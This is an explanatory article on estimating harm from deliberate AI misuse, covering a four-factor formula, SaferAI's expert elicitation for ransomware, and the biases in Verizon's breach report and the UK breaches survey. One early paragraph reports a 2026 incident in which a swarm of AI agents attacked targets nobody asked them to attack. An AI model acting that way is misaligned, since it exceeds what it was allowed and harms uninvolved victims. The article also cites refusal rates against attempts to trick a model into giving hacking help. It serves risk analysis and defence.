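# Estimating the harm from AI misuse with incident and usage data

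## What a misuse harm estimate contains

A misuse harm estimate is a forecast of the damage people will cause in a stated period by deliberately using an AI system to do harm. Examples of such damage include money lost to fraud and deaths after an attack on a power grid. AI companies, regulators, insurers and network security teams need some version of this forecast, but the records behind it are limited. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found many documented cases of AI-generated scams and blackmail but little systematic data on how common or severe they are.

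OpenAI faced a decision of this kind on August 7, 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in a forthcoming model called Astra. By September 1, when it published *Path to Astra* (2026), it had concluded that the model, with the right tools and access, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had delayed parts of the development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. It now judged that the safeguards reduced the risk of "severe harm" enough to release the model, and it did so later that month (OpenAI, 2026). The company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities, the *Preparedness Framework*, counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs hundreds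 of billions of dollars.

The evidence OpenAI published on September 1 measures capability and refusal rates rather than harm in dollars. Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. It refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Estimating harm in dollars from a refusal rate also requires knowing how many people will try, how often they will try again after a refusal, and how much their victims could lose. OpenAI expects the safeguards to slow or stop some legitimate work, including defensive security work. Whether they restrict too much or too little depends on how much harm they prevent, which can't be determined from a refusal rate alone.

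### Misuse, accidents and models acting on their own

Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system by a person or group to cause harm. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recounts a clear case from early 2025, in which a criminal with limited technical skill used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in one month, with ransom demands of up to $500,000. A clerk who pastes confidential files into a chatbot by mistake may also do damage, but that is an accident because the clerk meant no harm.

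Models can also cause harm that no person intended. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), describes the 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, though the economic damage was minimal. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage. That figure is a personal judgement about models out of control, so it should not be counted in a total for misuse.

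The separation matters for the arithmetic because an estimator of misuse can count attackers and ask what they would have done without AI, but there is no such comparison for a model that acts on its own. The risk organisation SaferAI acknowledges this limit in its method paper, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. Some cases are mixed, as when a criminal directs an agent to attack one company and the agent also breaks into a second. The simplest rule is to always count the whole event as misuse, because it began with the criminal's intent.

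### The four factors

Murray and colleagues treat risk as the frequency of some triggering event, times the probability that it leads to harm, times the size of the harm. For misuse they split the frequency in two, which gives the basic formula:

**expected yearly harm = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × damage per success**

"Expected" here means the average over many imagined repetitions of the same year. The split is useful because AI can lead new people into crime and help existing criminals work faster, and an expert can consider those two effects separately.

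In an invented example, 200 groups send forged invoices to companies. Each group runs five campaigns a year, 2% of campaigns succeed, and each success costs the victim $100,000. That makes 1,000 campaigns, 20 successes and $2 million in harm a year. If none of the groups gets significant help from AI, the $2 million is the baseline, the harm expected without such help. If an AI system then writes more convincing invoices and the success rate rises to 3%, expected harm rises to $3 million. The extra $1 million is the uplift, the increase over the baseline that AI causes.

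| | Baseline | Success rate raised | All four raised by a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 200 | 200 | 240 |
| Attempts per actor per year | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Probability of success | 2% | 3% | 2.4% |
| Damage per success | $100,000 | $100,000 | $120,000 |
| Successes per year | 20 | 30 | about 35 |
| Expected yearly harm | $2.0 million | $3.0 million | $4.1 million |

A rise of one fifth in any single factor would be easy to miss in noisy records, but four such rises together more than double the harm, as the last column shows. Something like this may be happening in cybercrime. SaferAI applied the formula to nine kinds of cyberattack, relying heavily on expert judgement. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) reports uplift in seven of the nine, with no single factor as the main driver. It distinguishes efficacy uplift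 (attacks succeed more often), volume uplift (attackers launch more of them) and target uplift (attackers reach richer or better defended victims), and advises against using its exact numbers for decisions yet.

Some sources use the word "uplift" less strictly. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a collection of cases from the company's own investigators, defines it both as a boost in capability and as the additional harm done with AI. Only the additional harm belongs in the formula, because capability can increase without increasing harm. A gang that uses AI to write malware in an hour instead of a week is much more capable, but if its real difficulty is collecting ransoms without being caught, its victims may lose no more than before.

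An estimate for a release decision also needs to subtract the uplift that attackers already get from other AI models. Suppose the invoice fraud costs $3 million a year with today's models and would cost $3.3 million after the release. AI's uplift over the baseline would then be $1.3 million, of which the release accounts for $300,000. Amazon's threshold, which Jackson and colleagues reproduce, includes a similar comparison, since it requires material uplift beyond what other public research or tools provide.

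Averaging across different kinds of attacker can also distort the estimate. Suppose that 160 of the 200 groups are amateurs, who succeed in 1% of attempts and take $25,000 each time they succeed, while the other 40 are professionals, who succeed in 6% and take $400,000. Each group still makes five attempts. The average success rate across all attempts is still 2%, and the average sum at stake per attempt is still $100,000, so multiplying as before gives $2 million. But the amateurs' 8 successes bring in $200,000 and the professionals' 12 bring in $4.8 million, for a total of $5 million. The first figure is too low because it uses the average damage over all attempts instead of the average over successful ones. Separate estimates for each kind of attacker help prevent this error but require more data.

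### Counting events

Multiplying the first three factors gives the frequency of misuse, and the fourth factor is its severity. Frequency is how many harmful events happen in a stated population and period, such as 300 bicycle thefts in one town in one year. Severity is how much harm one event does, such as the loss of a $600 bicycle.

A denominator is the population at risk, or the total activity, by which one divides the count. If thieves take 300 of a town's 15,000 bicycles in a year, the risk per bicycle is 2%. A city with 3,000 thefts and 300,000 bicycles has ten times as many thefts but half the risk per bicycle. The US aviation regulator uses flight hours as a denominator. It requires that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing occur less than once per billion flight hours, a limit that Murray and colleagues hold up as an example for AI. For AI misuse, the denominator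 could be, for example, the number of companies exposed to attack, users of a model, or conversations with it. The choice matters because abuse per million conversations can fall while total harm rises, if people hold many more conversations.

Incident data are records of harmful events that happened, such as breach reports and insurance claims. They provide evidence about successful misuse and the damage it caused, but they leave out unreported cases and contain few failed attempts. Telemetry is what systems record as they run, such as an AI company's usage logs. It can include failed attempts, along with harmless activity, but often not the resulting damage. For example, usage logs may show a request for a fraudulent email but not what the recipient lost.

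An estimator first has to decide what counts as one event. Anthropic describes hackers who broke into one software provider and, from there, took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. This can be counted as one event with 200 victims or as 200 events with one victim each. Either works if frequency and severity use the same definition. If the frequency comes from a source that counts victims and the severity from a source that counts break-ins, the estimate counts the same losses many times.

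### Why one number is not enough

An average doesn't show how likely a very large loss is. Suppose one kind of misuse causes 2,000 frauds a year at $100,000 each. Another has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing a $200 billion disaster and otherwise causes no harm. Both have an expected yearly harm of $200 million. Only the second could reach the level that OpenAI calls severe, and there is a 99% chance that ten years of records would include no such disaster. Real losses often fall between these two cases and are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few very large events make up much of the total.

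The inputs are also uncertain. Suppose an expert puts an 80% range around each factor in the invoice example, from half the central value to double it. Multiplying the four low ends gives $125,000 and multiplying the four high ends gives $32 million, but all four guesses are unlikely to be that far off in the same direction. Analysts usually handle this with Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a value for each factor from its range, multiplies the four, and repeats this thousands of times. If the errors are independent and each factor follows a lognormal distribution, which makes it as likely to be too high as too low by any given ratio, the 80% range for the total runs from about $500,000 to $8 million. The average of the draws is about $3.6 million, well above the central $2 million, because the high draws add more than the low ones take away. If the expert is too optimistic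 about every factor, the errors are not independent and the true range is wider.

Even if every factor were known exactly, the number of successful attacks would still vary by chance from year to year. If 20 successes are expected and attacks are independent, the actual count would fall between about 12 and 29 in most years. Murray and colleagues note that their experts' ranges cover uncertainty about the factors but not this natural variation. Such a range is therefore too narrow to use as a forecast of next year's losses. A complete estimate includes both sources of uncertainty, which allows statements such as "a 10% chance that losses exceed $8 million next year".

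### Who uses the estimate, and where its numbers come from

For each strong model, AI developers need to estimate the harm that would remain after safeguards, both with and without the release. In November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. A company that pauses releases has to decide that the remaining risk is low enough before it resumes them.

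Regulators need figures that they can check and compare across companies. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes laws that would require risk assessments from AI companies. But these assessments would be of little use if each company could choose its own unit of harm. The measuring tools are also immature. *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (National Academies, 2026) reports that there is no widely accepted framework for evaluating how well AI systems attack or defend computers.

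Insurers need the whole distribution of losses, because the average loss guides the premium and rare, huge losses determine how much capital they must hold. Defenders have less use for a total than for knowing which step of an attack AI has made easier. To show this, Murray and colleagues break each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques.

All of these users must decide which numbers can come from records and which must still come from judgement. At present most come from judgement, largely through structured studies of expert opinion. Murray and colleagues rely heavily on historical rates and case studies for the baseline, but they consider reports of AI-related incidents too scarce to support robust quantitative analysis. Anthropic says that it selected the most notable and novel activity it found for its published cases and that they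 are not typical misuse, so they cannot be used to estimate how often misuse occurs.

Damage per success is the most promising factor to measure, since victims and insurers have their own reasons to record losses. The number of attempts is harder because it depends on telemetry that private companies hold, and the probability of success cannot be calculated without it. The number of actors is harder still when one group uses many accounts or several groups share tools. Uplift is difficult for a different reason, which is that it requires a baseline for the harm attackers would cause without significant help from AI. In the invoice fraud example, good records could establish the total harm of $3 million a year. But the attributable fraction, meaning the share of harm that would not have happened without AI, is one third only because the example invents a $2 million baseline along with its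 other figures. Once all real attackers have significant help from AI, nobody can observe a year without it to measure that baseline.

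## How experts supply the numbers today

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for getting probabilities or quantities from specialists. SaferAI's December 2025 study of AI-aided cyberattacks used this procedure. Murray and colleagues published the inputs for one of their nine scenarios and their reasons for them, so a reader can trace each figure and see what would change if it were wrong.

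### From a scenario to an estimate

Each of the nine scenarios combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a method. They range from an amateur redirecting company invoices to a state agency stealing missile designs, with others involving data theft, ransomware and attacks on electricity companies. The researchers left out scenarios in which they expected AI to make little difference, so even if AI increases harm in most of the nine, it may not do so in most kinds of cybercrime.

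They then split each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, whose 14 tactics include getting into a network and moving from one machine to others. They kept only the steps where failure would ruin the attack. Since the attacker must succeed at every step, the probability of overall success is the product of the steps' probabilities, each conditional on success at the step before. An attack with three steps at 60%, 50% and 70% would succeed 21% of the time.

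For the baseline, the researchers mostly used data from a period when they thought criminals had not yet widely adopted AI. One outside expert reviewed each baseline. The researchers usually accepted the reviewer's changes, but acknowledge that seeing a finished model may have biased the reviewer towards its numbers.

To connect these factors to AI, the researchers used two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Cybench consists of security puzzles, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench contains real software flaws from programmes that pay outsiders to find them. The tasks sometimes match the crime poorly. For example, neither benchmark tests ransom negotiation, so they used Cybench for that step, reasoning that its cryptography tasks might indicate how well an attacker could encrypt a victim's files.

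Nine of the 43 cybersecurity specialists the researchers approached estimated the factors for one scenario, ransomware against small companies. They imagined an AI system that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. For each factor, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between the two. With ten factors and five difficulty levels, each person had 50 sets of answers to give. They then discussed their differences in an online workshop led by superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, and answered again without having to reach agreement. This is a version of the Delphi method, in which experts revise their estimates after seeing one another's reasoning.

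Doing the same for all nine scenarios would have taken too much of the experts' time, so for the other eight the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five invented specialists, such as a malware analyst and a threat intelligence analyst. One human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

The last step was a Monte Carlo simulation, as in the invoice example. In each repetition, the computer picked one expert at random and drew a value for each factor from that expert's ranges. It used one expert at a time because a person who expects many attacks may also expect them to succeed often, and mixing answers from different people would make such combinations look rarer than they are.

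The width of a range can change the average even when the best guess stays the same. For quantities such as the number of attempts, the researchers used a curve with this average:

**average = (lowest possible value + 4 × most likely value + highest possible value) ÷ 6**

Suppose a group most likely makes 200 attempts a year, with limits of 50 and 650. The average is 250. If an expert narrows the limits to 100 and 300, the average falls to 200.

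### Where the ransomware baseline came from

The criminals in the published scenario work in groups of about ten. They are affiliates, who use a larger operator's ransomware and give the operator a share of the ransom. They exploit flaws in internet-facing software to break into companies with $10 million to $50 million in revenue. They then steal the data and encrypt it, a combination known as double extortion.

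To estimate the number of these groups, Murray and colleagues started from LockBit, an operator that had 193 affiliates at its height. They assumed that the three largest operators had 150 affiliates each and five others had 50 each, for a total of 700. They assumed that about 200 of these were ten-person groups. They then assumed that 40% of these groups attack companies of the right size, 40% of those use double extortion, and 29% of those enter through software flaws, which leaves about ten groups.

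Several of these percentages come from surveys or incident reports, but they describe shares of attacks or victims rather than shares of groups. The most directly usable figure the researchers found for double extortion was 40%, but other sources put data theft at 83% to 96% of ransomware cases, some of which may have involved no encryption. Using 83% instead of 40% would have roughly doubled the number of groups and therefore the final estimate.

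The estimate of the number of attempts is weaker still, because the researchers found little data on failed attacks. They made three estimates of the attempts per group each year: 150 from the staff time available, 350 from records of successful attacks, and 400 from the income a group might need to stay motivated. They settled on 200.

The figure of 350 attempts assumes three to four successes per person per year, ten people per group and a success rate of about 10%. But the finished model has a success rate of 6.4%, which would imply about 550 attempts. Some of the underlying records count successes per affiliate, and an affiliate can be a whole group. If three to four successes is the total for a group, the same calculation at 10% gives 35 attempts, a tenth of the original figure.

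The 6.4% comes from multiplying the estimated chances of success at nine steps. The central estimates range from 50% for running malicious code to 90% for collecting data. The researchers based some of them partly on statistics about defences. For example, one source reported that 58% of backups fail during recovery, which supports a high value for encrypting the victim's files, the final step. But the researchers had no measured success rates for this kind of attacker against this kind of company, so they relied mostly on judgement.

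There is better evidence for the damage per attack. A survey by the security company Sophos put the recovery cost at $638,000 for firms with 100 to 250 employees, which the researchers rounded to $650,000. They estimated an average ransom of $550,000 by adjusting another Sophos figure. Since about 30% of victims pay, the expected ransom is $165,000 per successful attack, which brings the total expected damage to $815,000.

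| Input | Central value | Basis | Data or judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliates of the main operators | 700 | LockBit's size, extended to other operators | Mostly judgement |
| Ten-person groups | 200 | Assumed share of affiliates | Judgement |
| Share attacking companies of this size | 40% | Reports on victims' revenue | Data, adapted |
| Share using double extortion | 40% | One of several conflicting figures | Data, selected by judgement |
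| Share entering through software flaws | 29% | Survey of victims | Data |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | Compromise between 150, 350 and 400 | Judgement |
| Probability of technical success | 6.4% | Nine steps, informed by statistics on defences | Mostly judgement |
| Share of victims who pay | 30% | Reports on ransom negotiations | Data |
| Average ransom when paid | $550,000 | Survey figure, scaled up | Data, adapted |
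| Recovery cost | $650,000 | Survey of victims | Data |

Multiplying ten groups by 200 attempts each, a 6.4% success rate and about $0.8 million in damage per success gives $102 million a year. As a check, the researchers extended the groups' ransom income to all affiliates and got about $600 million. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, put the global total for 2024 at $813 million. The two ransom figures are reasonably close, but that doesn't validate the separate inputs, because an overestimate of attempts could cancel an underestimate of the success rate. The check also leaves out recovery costs, which make up four fifths of the damage.

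### What the experts predicted

Among the seven scenarios with uplift, phishing by amateurs had the largest increase. In the other two, ransomware against large companies and espionage by states, expected harm was lower with the best AI of late 2025 than without AI. One explanation from the simulated experts was that AI tools might hinder these attackers. But at least part of the apparent fall comes from the method, because the language model tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline, which lowers the average, as in the example of the 200 attempts.

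For ransomware against small companies, the simulated experts' most likely total was about $103 million a year with late-2025 AI, with a 90% range of $9 million to $1.7 billion. For a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks, the most likely total was $196 million, with a range of $30 million to $2.9 billion. Models have improved so much since late 2025 that the second estimate is probably more relevant now. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, which makes sense given how wide the ranges are.

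The human experts expected a much larger increase in the same scenario, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were often lower, by up to 70%. The estimates for the eight scenarios without a human panel may therefore be too low.

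The humans also disagreed with one another far more about quantities than about probabilities, and the gap grew as the imagined AI became more capable. This may be partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%, while a number of attacks has no upper limit.

An earlier pilot shows in more detail how such disagreements arise. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked experts how likely a criminal group is to succeed at a single step, creating and deploying malware. Professional forecasters had put the probability at 25% without AI. The experts saw five Cybench tasks, which had taken the fastest human teams between 7 minutes and five and a half hours. For each task, they estimated the group's chances with help from an AI that could solve that task but nothing harder.

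Seven experts answered every question, but the researchers excluded two who had misread what was being asked. The remaining experts estimated that the AI of the time raised the probability to 30–35%, and that AI able to solve the hardest tasks would raise it to 40–65%. The experts had worked in two separate discussion groups, and the second range is wide mostly because the groups disagreed. On the fourth task, final estimates were 55% to 60% in one group and 33% in the other, so the average of just under 50% matched no expert's estimate.

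The more worried group reasoned that many criminals lack technical skill and would gain a lot from an AI that has it. The other group thought that real malware work involves many connected problems, so solving isolated puzzles would help little. More puzzles of the same kind would not settle the disagreement. Murray and colleagues recommend tests closer to real attacks, such as uplift studies, which compare people working with and without AI. The split may also be partly due to how the discussions went, since each small group settled on its own line of reasoning.

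### How far to trust the estimates

The best test of a forecaster is to compare many forecasts with what happened. An expert is well calibrated if, for example, their 80% ranges contain the true value about 80% of the time. Few such comparisons have been made for harm from AI misuse. Some forecasts concern periods that have not ended. Respondents in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* considered damage in 2026, and those in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* considered epidemics in 2028. Even when those years are over, a single outcome will be weak evidence of a forecast's accuracy. If an expert gives a disaster a 5% chance and it does not happen, the right figure could still have been 1% or 20%.

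SaferAI's ransomware estimate is hard to score for a different reason. Public statistics don't include separate figures for losses caused by ten-person affiliate groups that use double extortion and enter small companies through software flaws. The researchers could make future forecasts easier to test by also asking experts to predict something that an insurer or government agency already counts.

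As a weaker test, Murray and colleagues checked whether experts whose estimates were far from the group's average also gave wider ranges, as they should if they took their colleagues' disagreement seriously. The correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, which suggests that some were overconfident or underconfident. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently ignoring it. These checks can expose careless answers, but consistent estimates can still be wrong.

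Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, compared estimates from panels of simulated experts with known benchmark results and found correlations of 0.87 to 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. This is encouraging evidence that the panels can judge which tasks are harder, but weaker evidence that they can estimate the size of a harm, because estimates that were all half the true value would still have a correlation of 1.

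Despite these doubts, experts can reason about threats that have not yet caused losses, which records of past attacks do not cover. In SaferAI's workshop, some doubted that AI would create many new ransomware groups, because the main barriers to entry are not technical. LockBit, for instance, demanded a deposit of one bitcoin from new affiliates. Others answered that newcomers could work alone with old, publicly available ransomware code. A count of last year's attacks can't settle which barriers AI will remove, and researchers can't run a realistic trial with state spies or test a model that does not exist yet. The US nuclear regulator also uses expert elicitation to estimate the risks of power plants.

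The case against expert estimates is strongest for absolute numbers. Panels are small, and few specialists know both AI and cybercrime. Larger panels are possible for broader questions; *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) used ratings of 24 AI risks from 272 experts. But rating risks is a different task from estimating how many attacks a gang attempts in a year, and the members of a large panel can still all make the same mistake.

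Splitting the problem into factors brings its own errors. If attacks become more profitable, more criminals will attempt them, and if losses rise, companies will spend more on defence. SaferAI's models leave out such reactions. They also assume that attackers have full access to an AI system's dangerous abilities, so they do not estimate the harm that remains after safeguards. An expert who answers one question about total damage can take all of this into account, but it is then harder to find out why two experts disagree. It would be worth asking experts for both the separate factors and the total. If the total they give directly is ten times the one calculated from the factors, some assumption needs checking.

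Experts also don't have to express everything as a probability. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) accepts that expert judgement may be the best evidence available on catastrophic AI risk, but also recommends other ways of describing uncertainty. For ordinary cybercrime, the evidence so far supports using experts mainly to judge which steps AI makes easier and why. Their estimates of how many groups exist and how often those groups attack deserve less trust, and somebody could in principle count both.

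### Records that could inform each factor

Some useful counts already exist. Outsiders know roughly how many affiliates LockBit had because police action and a data breach both exposed its internal records. The research organisation GovAI has published *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* as a baseline for judging how much damage AI adds. A global total like this can serve as an upper limit on the sum of separate scenarios. The table matches each factor to the records that might replace or narrow an expert's guess.

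| Factor | Records that might inform it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | Court cases, criminal groups' leaked or seized files, AI companies' abuse reports | Groups that nobody has identified, and groups that use many accounts |
| Attempts per actor per year | AI usage logs, sensors that detect attacks, statistics on exploited software flaws | Who made each attempt, and whether a mere scan counts as one |
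| Probability of success | Breach reports set against counts of attempts, investigators' case files, uplift studies | Failed attacks, which victims rarely notice or report |
| Damage per success | Insurance claims, breach reports, complaints to the police, victim surveys, GovAI's global baseline | Uninsured and unreported losses, and very large losses too rare to appear in the records |

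## Breach reports

Security companies, insurers and police forces each see some computer break-ins. A breach report pools their records to describe how attackers got in, whom they hit and what they took. The main example is Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, the 19th edition of the US telecoms company's annual study. It covers 31,861 incidents in 145 countries, including 22,625 breaches, from November 2024 to October 2025.

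The report shows what the known attacks have in common. Even with so many cases, readers can't use it to work out how often organisations suffer attacks, because nobody knows how many organisations would have appeared in the data if criminals had attacked them.

### How a hundred sources become one dataset

Verizon defines an incident as an event that compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information, and a breach as an incident with confirmed disclosure of data to an unauthorised person. Verizon's dataset contains 5,514 denial of service incidents, in which attackers flood a system with traffic until it stops working, and only three of them were breaches. An estimator who counts only breaches would miss almost all of these attacks, however much harm they did.

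Nearly 100 organisations contribute records to Verizon. Verizon's own investigators enter their cases in VERIS, a standard vocabulary with fields for who acted, what they did, which systems they affected and what happened to the data. Some contributors also use VERIS, and Verizon converts the rest of the records. It leaves out attacks on private individuals. It also normally leaves out incidents with fewer than seven details across 34 fields, though confirmed breaches and denial of service attacks can qualify with less.

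Contributors remove anything that would identify a victim, so Verizon can't match its records with public accounts of the same attack. This presumably also makes it harder to notice when two contributors have reported the same breach.

Mistakes, such as sending a letter to the wrong person, caused 1,750 of the breaches. Verizon's "Misuse" category covers insiders who abuse their access to an employer's systems, not the misuse of AI. These insiders' most common motive is convenience, as when an employee emails company files home to keep working. An estimate of deliberate harm should exclude the mistakes and the cases of convenience.

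### Why 48% is not a company's risk

Ransomware was involved in 48% of the breaches. In an appendix to the report, the risk specialist Tony Martin-Vegue warns readers not to take this as a 48% chance of being hit. An attack enters the dataset only if it succeeds, somebody notices it, a contributor learns of it and the record meets Verizon's criteria. The 48% is a share of the cases that met all of these conditions.

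An invented example shows what breach reports leave out. Suppose a country has 100,000 companies, and 1,700 of them suffer one breach each in a year. Of the ransomware breaches, 60% reach the dataset, because a demand for money is hard to overlook. Only 20% of the other breaches do, because many victims never notice that someone has copied their files.

| | Ransomware | Other breaches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
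| Breaches that happened | 400 | 1,300 | 1,700 |
| Portion that reached the dataset | 60% | 20% | 29% |
| Breaches in the dataset | 240 | 260 | 500 |
| Share of breaches in the dataset | 48% | 52% | 100% |
| Share of breaches that happened | 24% | 76% | 100% |

Suppose 400 of a country's 100,000 companies suffer a ransomware breach, and another 1,300 suffer a breach of some other kind. If 60% of the ransomware breaches and 20% of the others are reported, the dataset has 500 records, 240 of them ransomware. Ransomware then makes up 48% of the records but only about 24% of the breaches that happened. Correcting that share requires the two reporting rates, which the records don't include. The records also don't include the number of companies that could have been hit, which is needed to calculate a company's chance of suffering a ransomware breach. That chance is 0.4% in this example, but it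 would be 4% if the country had only 10,000 companies, and the dataset would be the same.

### How changes in method move the figures

Verizon also reports how attackers first got in, excluding mistakes and insider cases. They exploited a software vulnerability in 31% of these breaches, up from 20% a year earlier, making this the most common way in. The 31% includes breaches by attackers who used no AI, although the headline of ThaiCERT's *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026) refers to AI-assisted exploitation.

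Over the same period, the share that began with stolen passwords or other login details fell from 22% to 13%. A third of this apparent fall comes from the addition of a new category, pretexting, in which an attacker talks a victim into helping, for example by phoning and posing as the IT help desk. Some of these cases also involve stolen login details and would otherwise have been counted in the old category. Verizon says the share would have been 16% without the new category. The 13% also covers only breaches that began with stolen login details, while attackers used them at some stage in 39% of breaches.

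Verizon's sample also changed, because it recruited more contributors and collected more records in bulk from public extortion and espionage campaigns and from the activity of ransomware groups. A single campaign can have many victims. In 2025, for example, a ransomware gang used a previously unknown flaw in Oracle's E-Business Suite, a package of business software, to compromise more than 100 organisations.

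Suppose a dataset has 1,000 breaches, of which 200 began with a software flaw and 220 with stolen login details. The analysts then add a campaign in which a gang used one software flaw against 160 organisations. The share of breaches that began with a software flaw rises from 20% to 31%, and the share that began with stolen login details falls from 22% to 19%, even though their number is still 220. The increase reflects real harm to 160 more victims if the campaign is new, but only better collection if similar campaigns happened the year before and nobody recorded them. Estimating how much this explains Verizon's own figures would require recalculating them without the bulk records.

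Geography can have a similar effect. In North America, 30% of breaches began with attackers exploiting a vulnerability, compared with 47% in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Verizon has spent the past few years trying to reduce its dataset's bias towards North America. If it succeeds, the global share could rise even if neither region's share changes.

Comparing figures from different editions is riskier still. Network devices such as routers were involved in 0.3% of breaches in the 2025 edition and 5% in the 2026 edition. Between the two, Verizon changed how it classifies some remote access cases. Under the new rules the earlier figure would have been 1.5%, so the like-for-like increase is a little over threefold, not seventeenfold. Verizon also revised its median ransom payments for 2023 and 2024 after new contributors supplied more data. An estimator who wants a trend should take the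 whole series from the latest edition.

### The biases Verizon acknowledges

Verizon names three sources of bias. The first is random error, which comes from having a sample instead of every breach. Verizon puts it at no more than 0.9 percentage points for figures based on all the breaches in its dataset. The second is sampling bias, which arises because some cases, such as publicly disclosed breaches, are more likely to enter the dataset than others, such as classified ones. Verizon accepts that ransomware may be overrepresented because so many samples are available. The third is confirmation bias. Verizon's analysts look for patterns in the entire dataset, so they have no separate data for testing what they find.

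The margin of 0.9 points covers only random error. In the example of the 100,000 companies, collecting ten times as many records would narrow the margin, but the ransomware share would stay at 48% as long as ransomware cases were three times as likely as others to reach the dataset.

Ransomware records may also include attacks that never happened. Gangs publish lists of their victims, partly to advertise themselves to other criminals, and Verizon reports that some gangs repost old breaches or invent new ones. Its analysts compared these lists with known payments and found that, for the median gang, about 9% of the listed victims had paid. In a separate set of 400 cases, 31% of victims paid. Verizon takes the lower figure as a sign that many entries could be fabricated. But some victims who pay quickly never appear on the lists, which would also lower that figure.

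### Surveys of businesses

A survey can supply the missing denominator because researchers choose whom to ask before they know who has been attacked. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) runs one with the Home Office. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (DSIT, 2026) covered a random sample of 2,112 businesses, interviewed between August and December 2025. Statisticians then weighted the answers to match UK businesses, excluding sole traders, by size, sector and region.

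The survey gives several frequencies, depending on what counts as an event:

- 43% of businesses, or about 612,000, identified a breach or attack in the previous 12 months. This includes failed attempts, and 38% of businesses reported phishing, which means fraudulent emails or websites.
- 19% were victims of a cybercrime. DSIT counts phishing here only if someone responded to the message or the attacker had tailored it to the business.
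- 3%, or about 38,000, were victims of a cybercrime other than phishing.

Multiplying the 43% by the cost of a serious break-in would greatly exaggerate the harm. DSIT also counts each crime only once. If a hacker breaks in and then installs ransomware, the business reports one ransomware crime and no hacking crime. In Verizon's dataset, by contrast, a single breach can appear under hacking, malware and social engineering, so the percentages can add up to more than 100%.

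In DSIT's survey, 1% of UK businesses were targeted with ransomware, compared with 3% in each of the two previous surveys. Over roughly the same period, ransomware's share of breaches in Verizon's dataset rose from 44% to 48%. These figures can both be right, because DSIT's is a proportion of UK businesses and Verizon's is a proportion of known breaches worldwide. DSIT's figure is the better guide to how often UK businesses are attacked.

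The denominator also affects which companies appear most at risk. Verizon describes small organisations as disproportionately affected by ransomware, and about 96% of the ransomware victims whose size it knows have fewer than 1,000 employees. But most companies are small, so a gang that picked companies at random would also hit mostly small ones. In the UK, 97% of businesses other than sole traders have fewer than 50 employees, according to DSIT. In the survey, 7% of businesses with at least 250 employees reported being targeted with ransomware, against 1% of all businesses. Only 155 large businesses took part, so the 7% is based on about 11 of them, and large businesses may be better at detecting attacks. Still, this evidence suggests that a large company is more at risk than a small one.

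Even a sample of 2,112 businesses gives imprecise estimates of rare events. DSIT estimates that about 9,000 UK businesses suffered a ransomware crime, in which attackers demanded a ransom. That is around 0.6% of businesses, or roughly a dozen in the sample. Given sampling error alone, the true number could be anywhere from about 5,000 to 17,000.

Surveys are even less reliable for measuring severity. The median business put the cost of its most disruptive breach or attack at £0, and 95% put it at £4,000 or less. Verizon cites a loss of £1.9 billion from the 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, which stopped production for five weeks and affected about 5,000 other organisations. Spread over all 612,000 businesses that identified a breach or attack, that loss would average about £3,100 each. A random sample will probably miss the company with the largest loss. If the sample includes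 it, the estimated total will be far too high, because each respondent represents hundreds of others.

The survey also depends on what businesses notice and are willing to admit. DSIT warns that businesses with the worst incidents may be less likely to take part, and it now calls the costs "perceived" because many organisations don't track them. The survey could still help interpret other sources, because it asks whether businesses report incidents. Only 40% of businesses that identified a breach or attack reported the most disruptive one to anybody outside the organisation. The proportion may be higher for serious attacks, since most of the incidents in the survey were phishing.

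### Legal notification registers

Some laws require organisations to report certain events to the government. A register of these reports should be more complete than one that relies on voluntary reports, at least for the organisations and events the law covers. Which events those are varies by law, so a register of personal data breaches would include a hospital letter sent to the wrong patient but could leave out an attack that closed a factory without exposing anyone's data.

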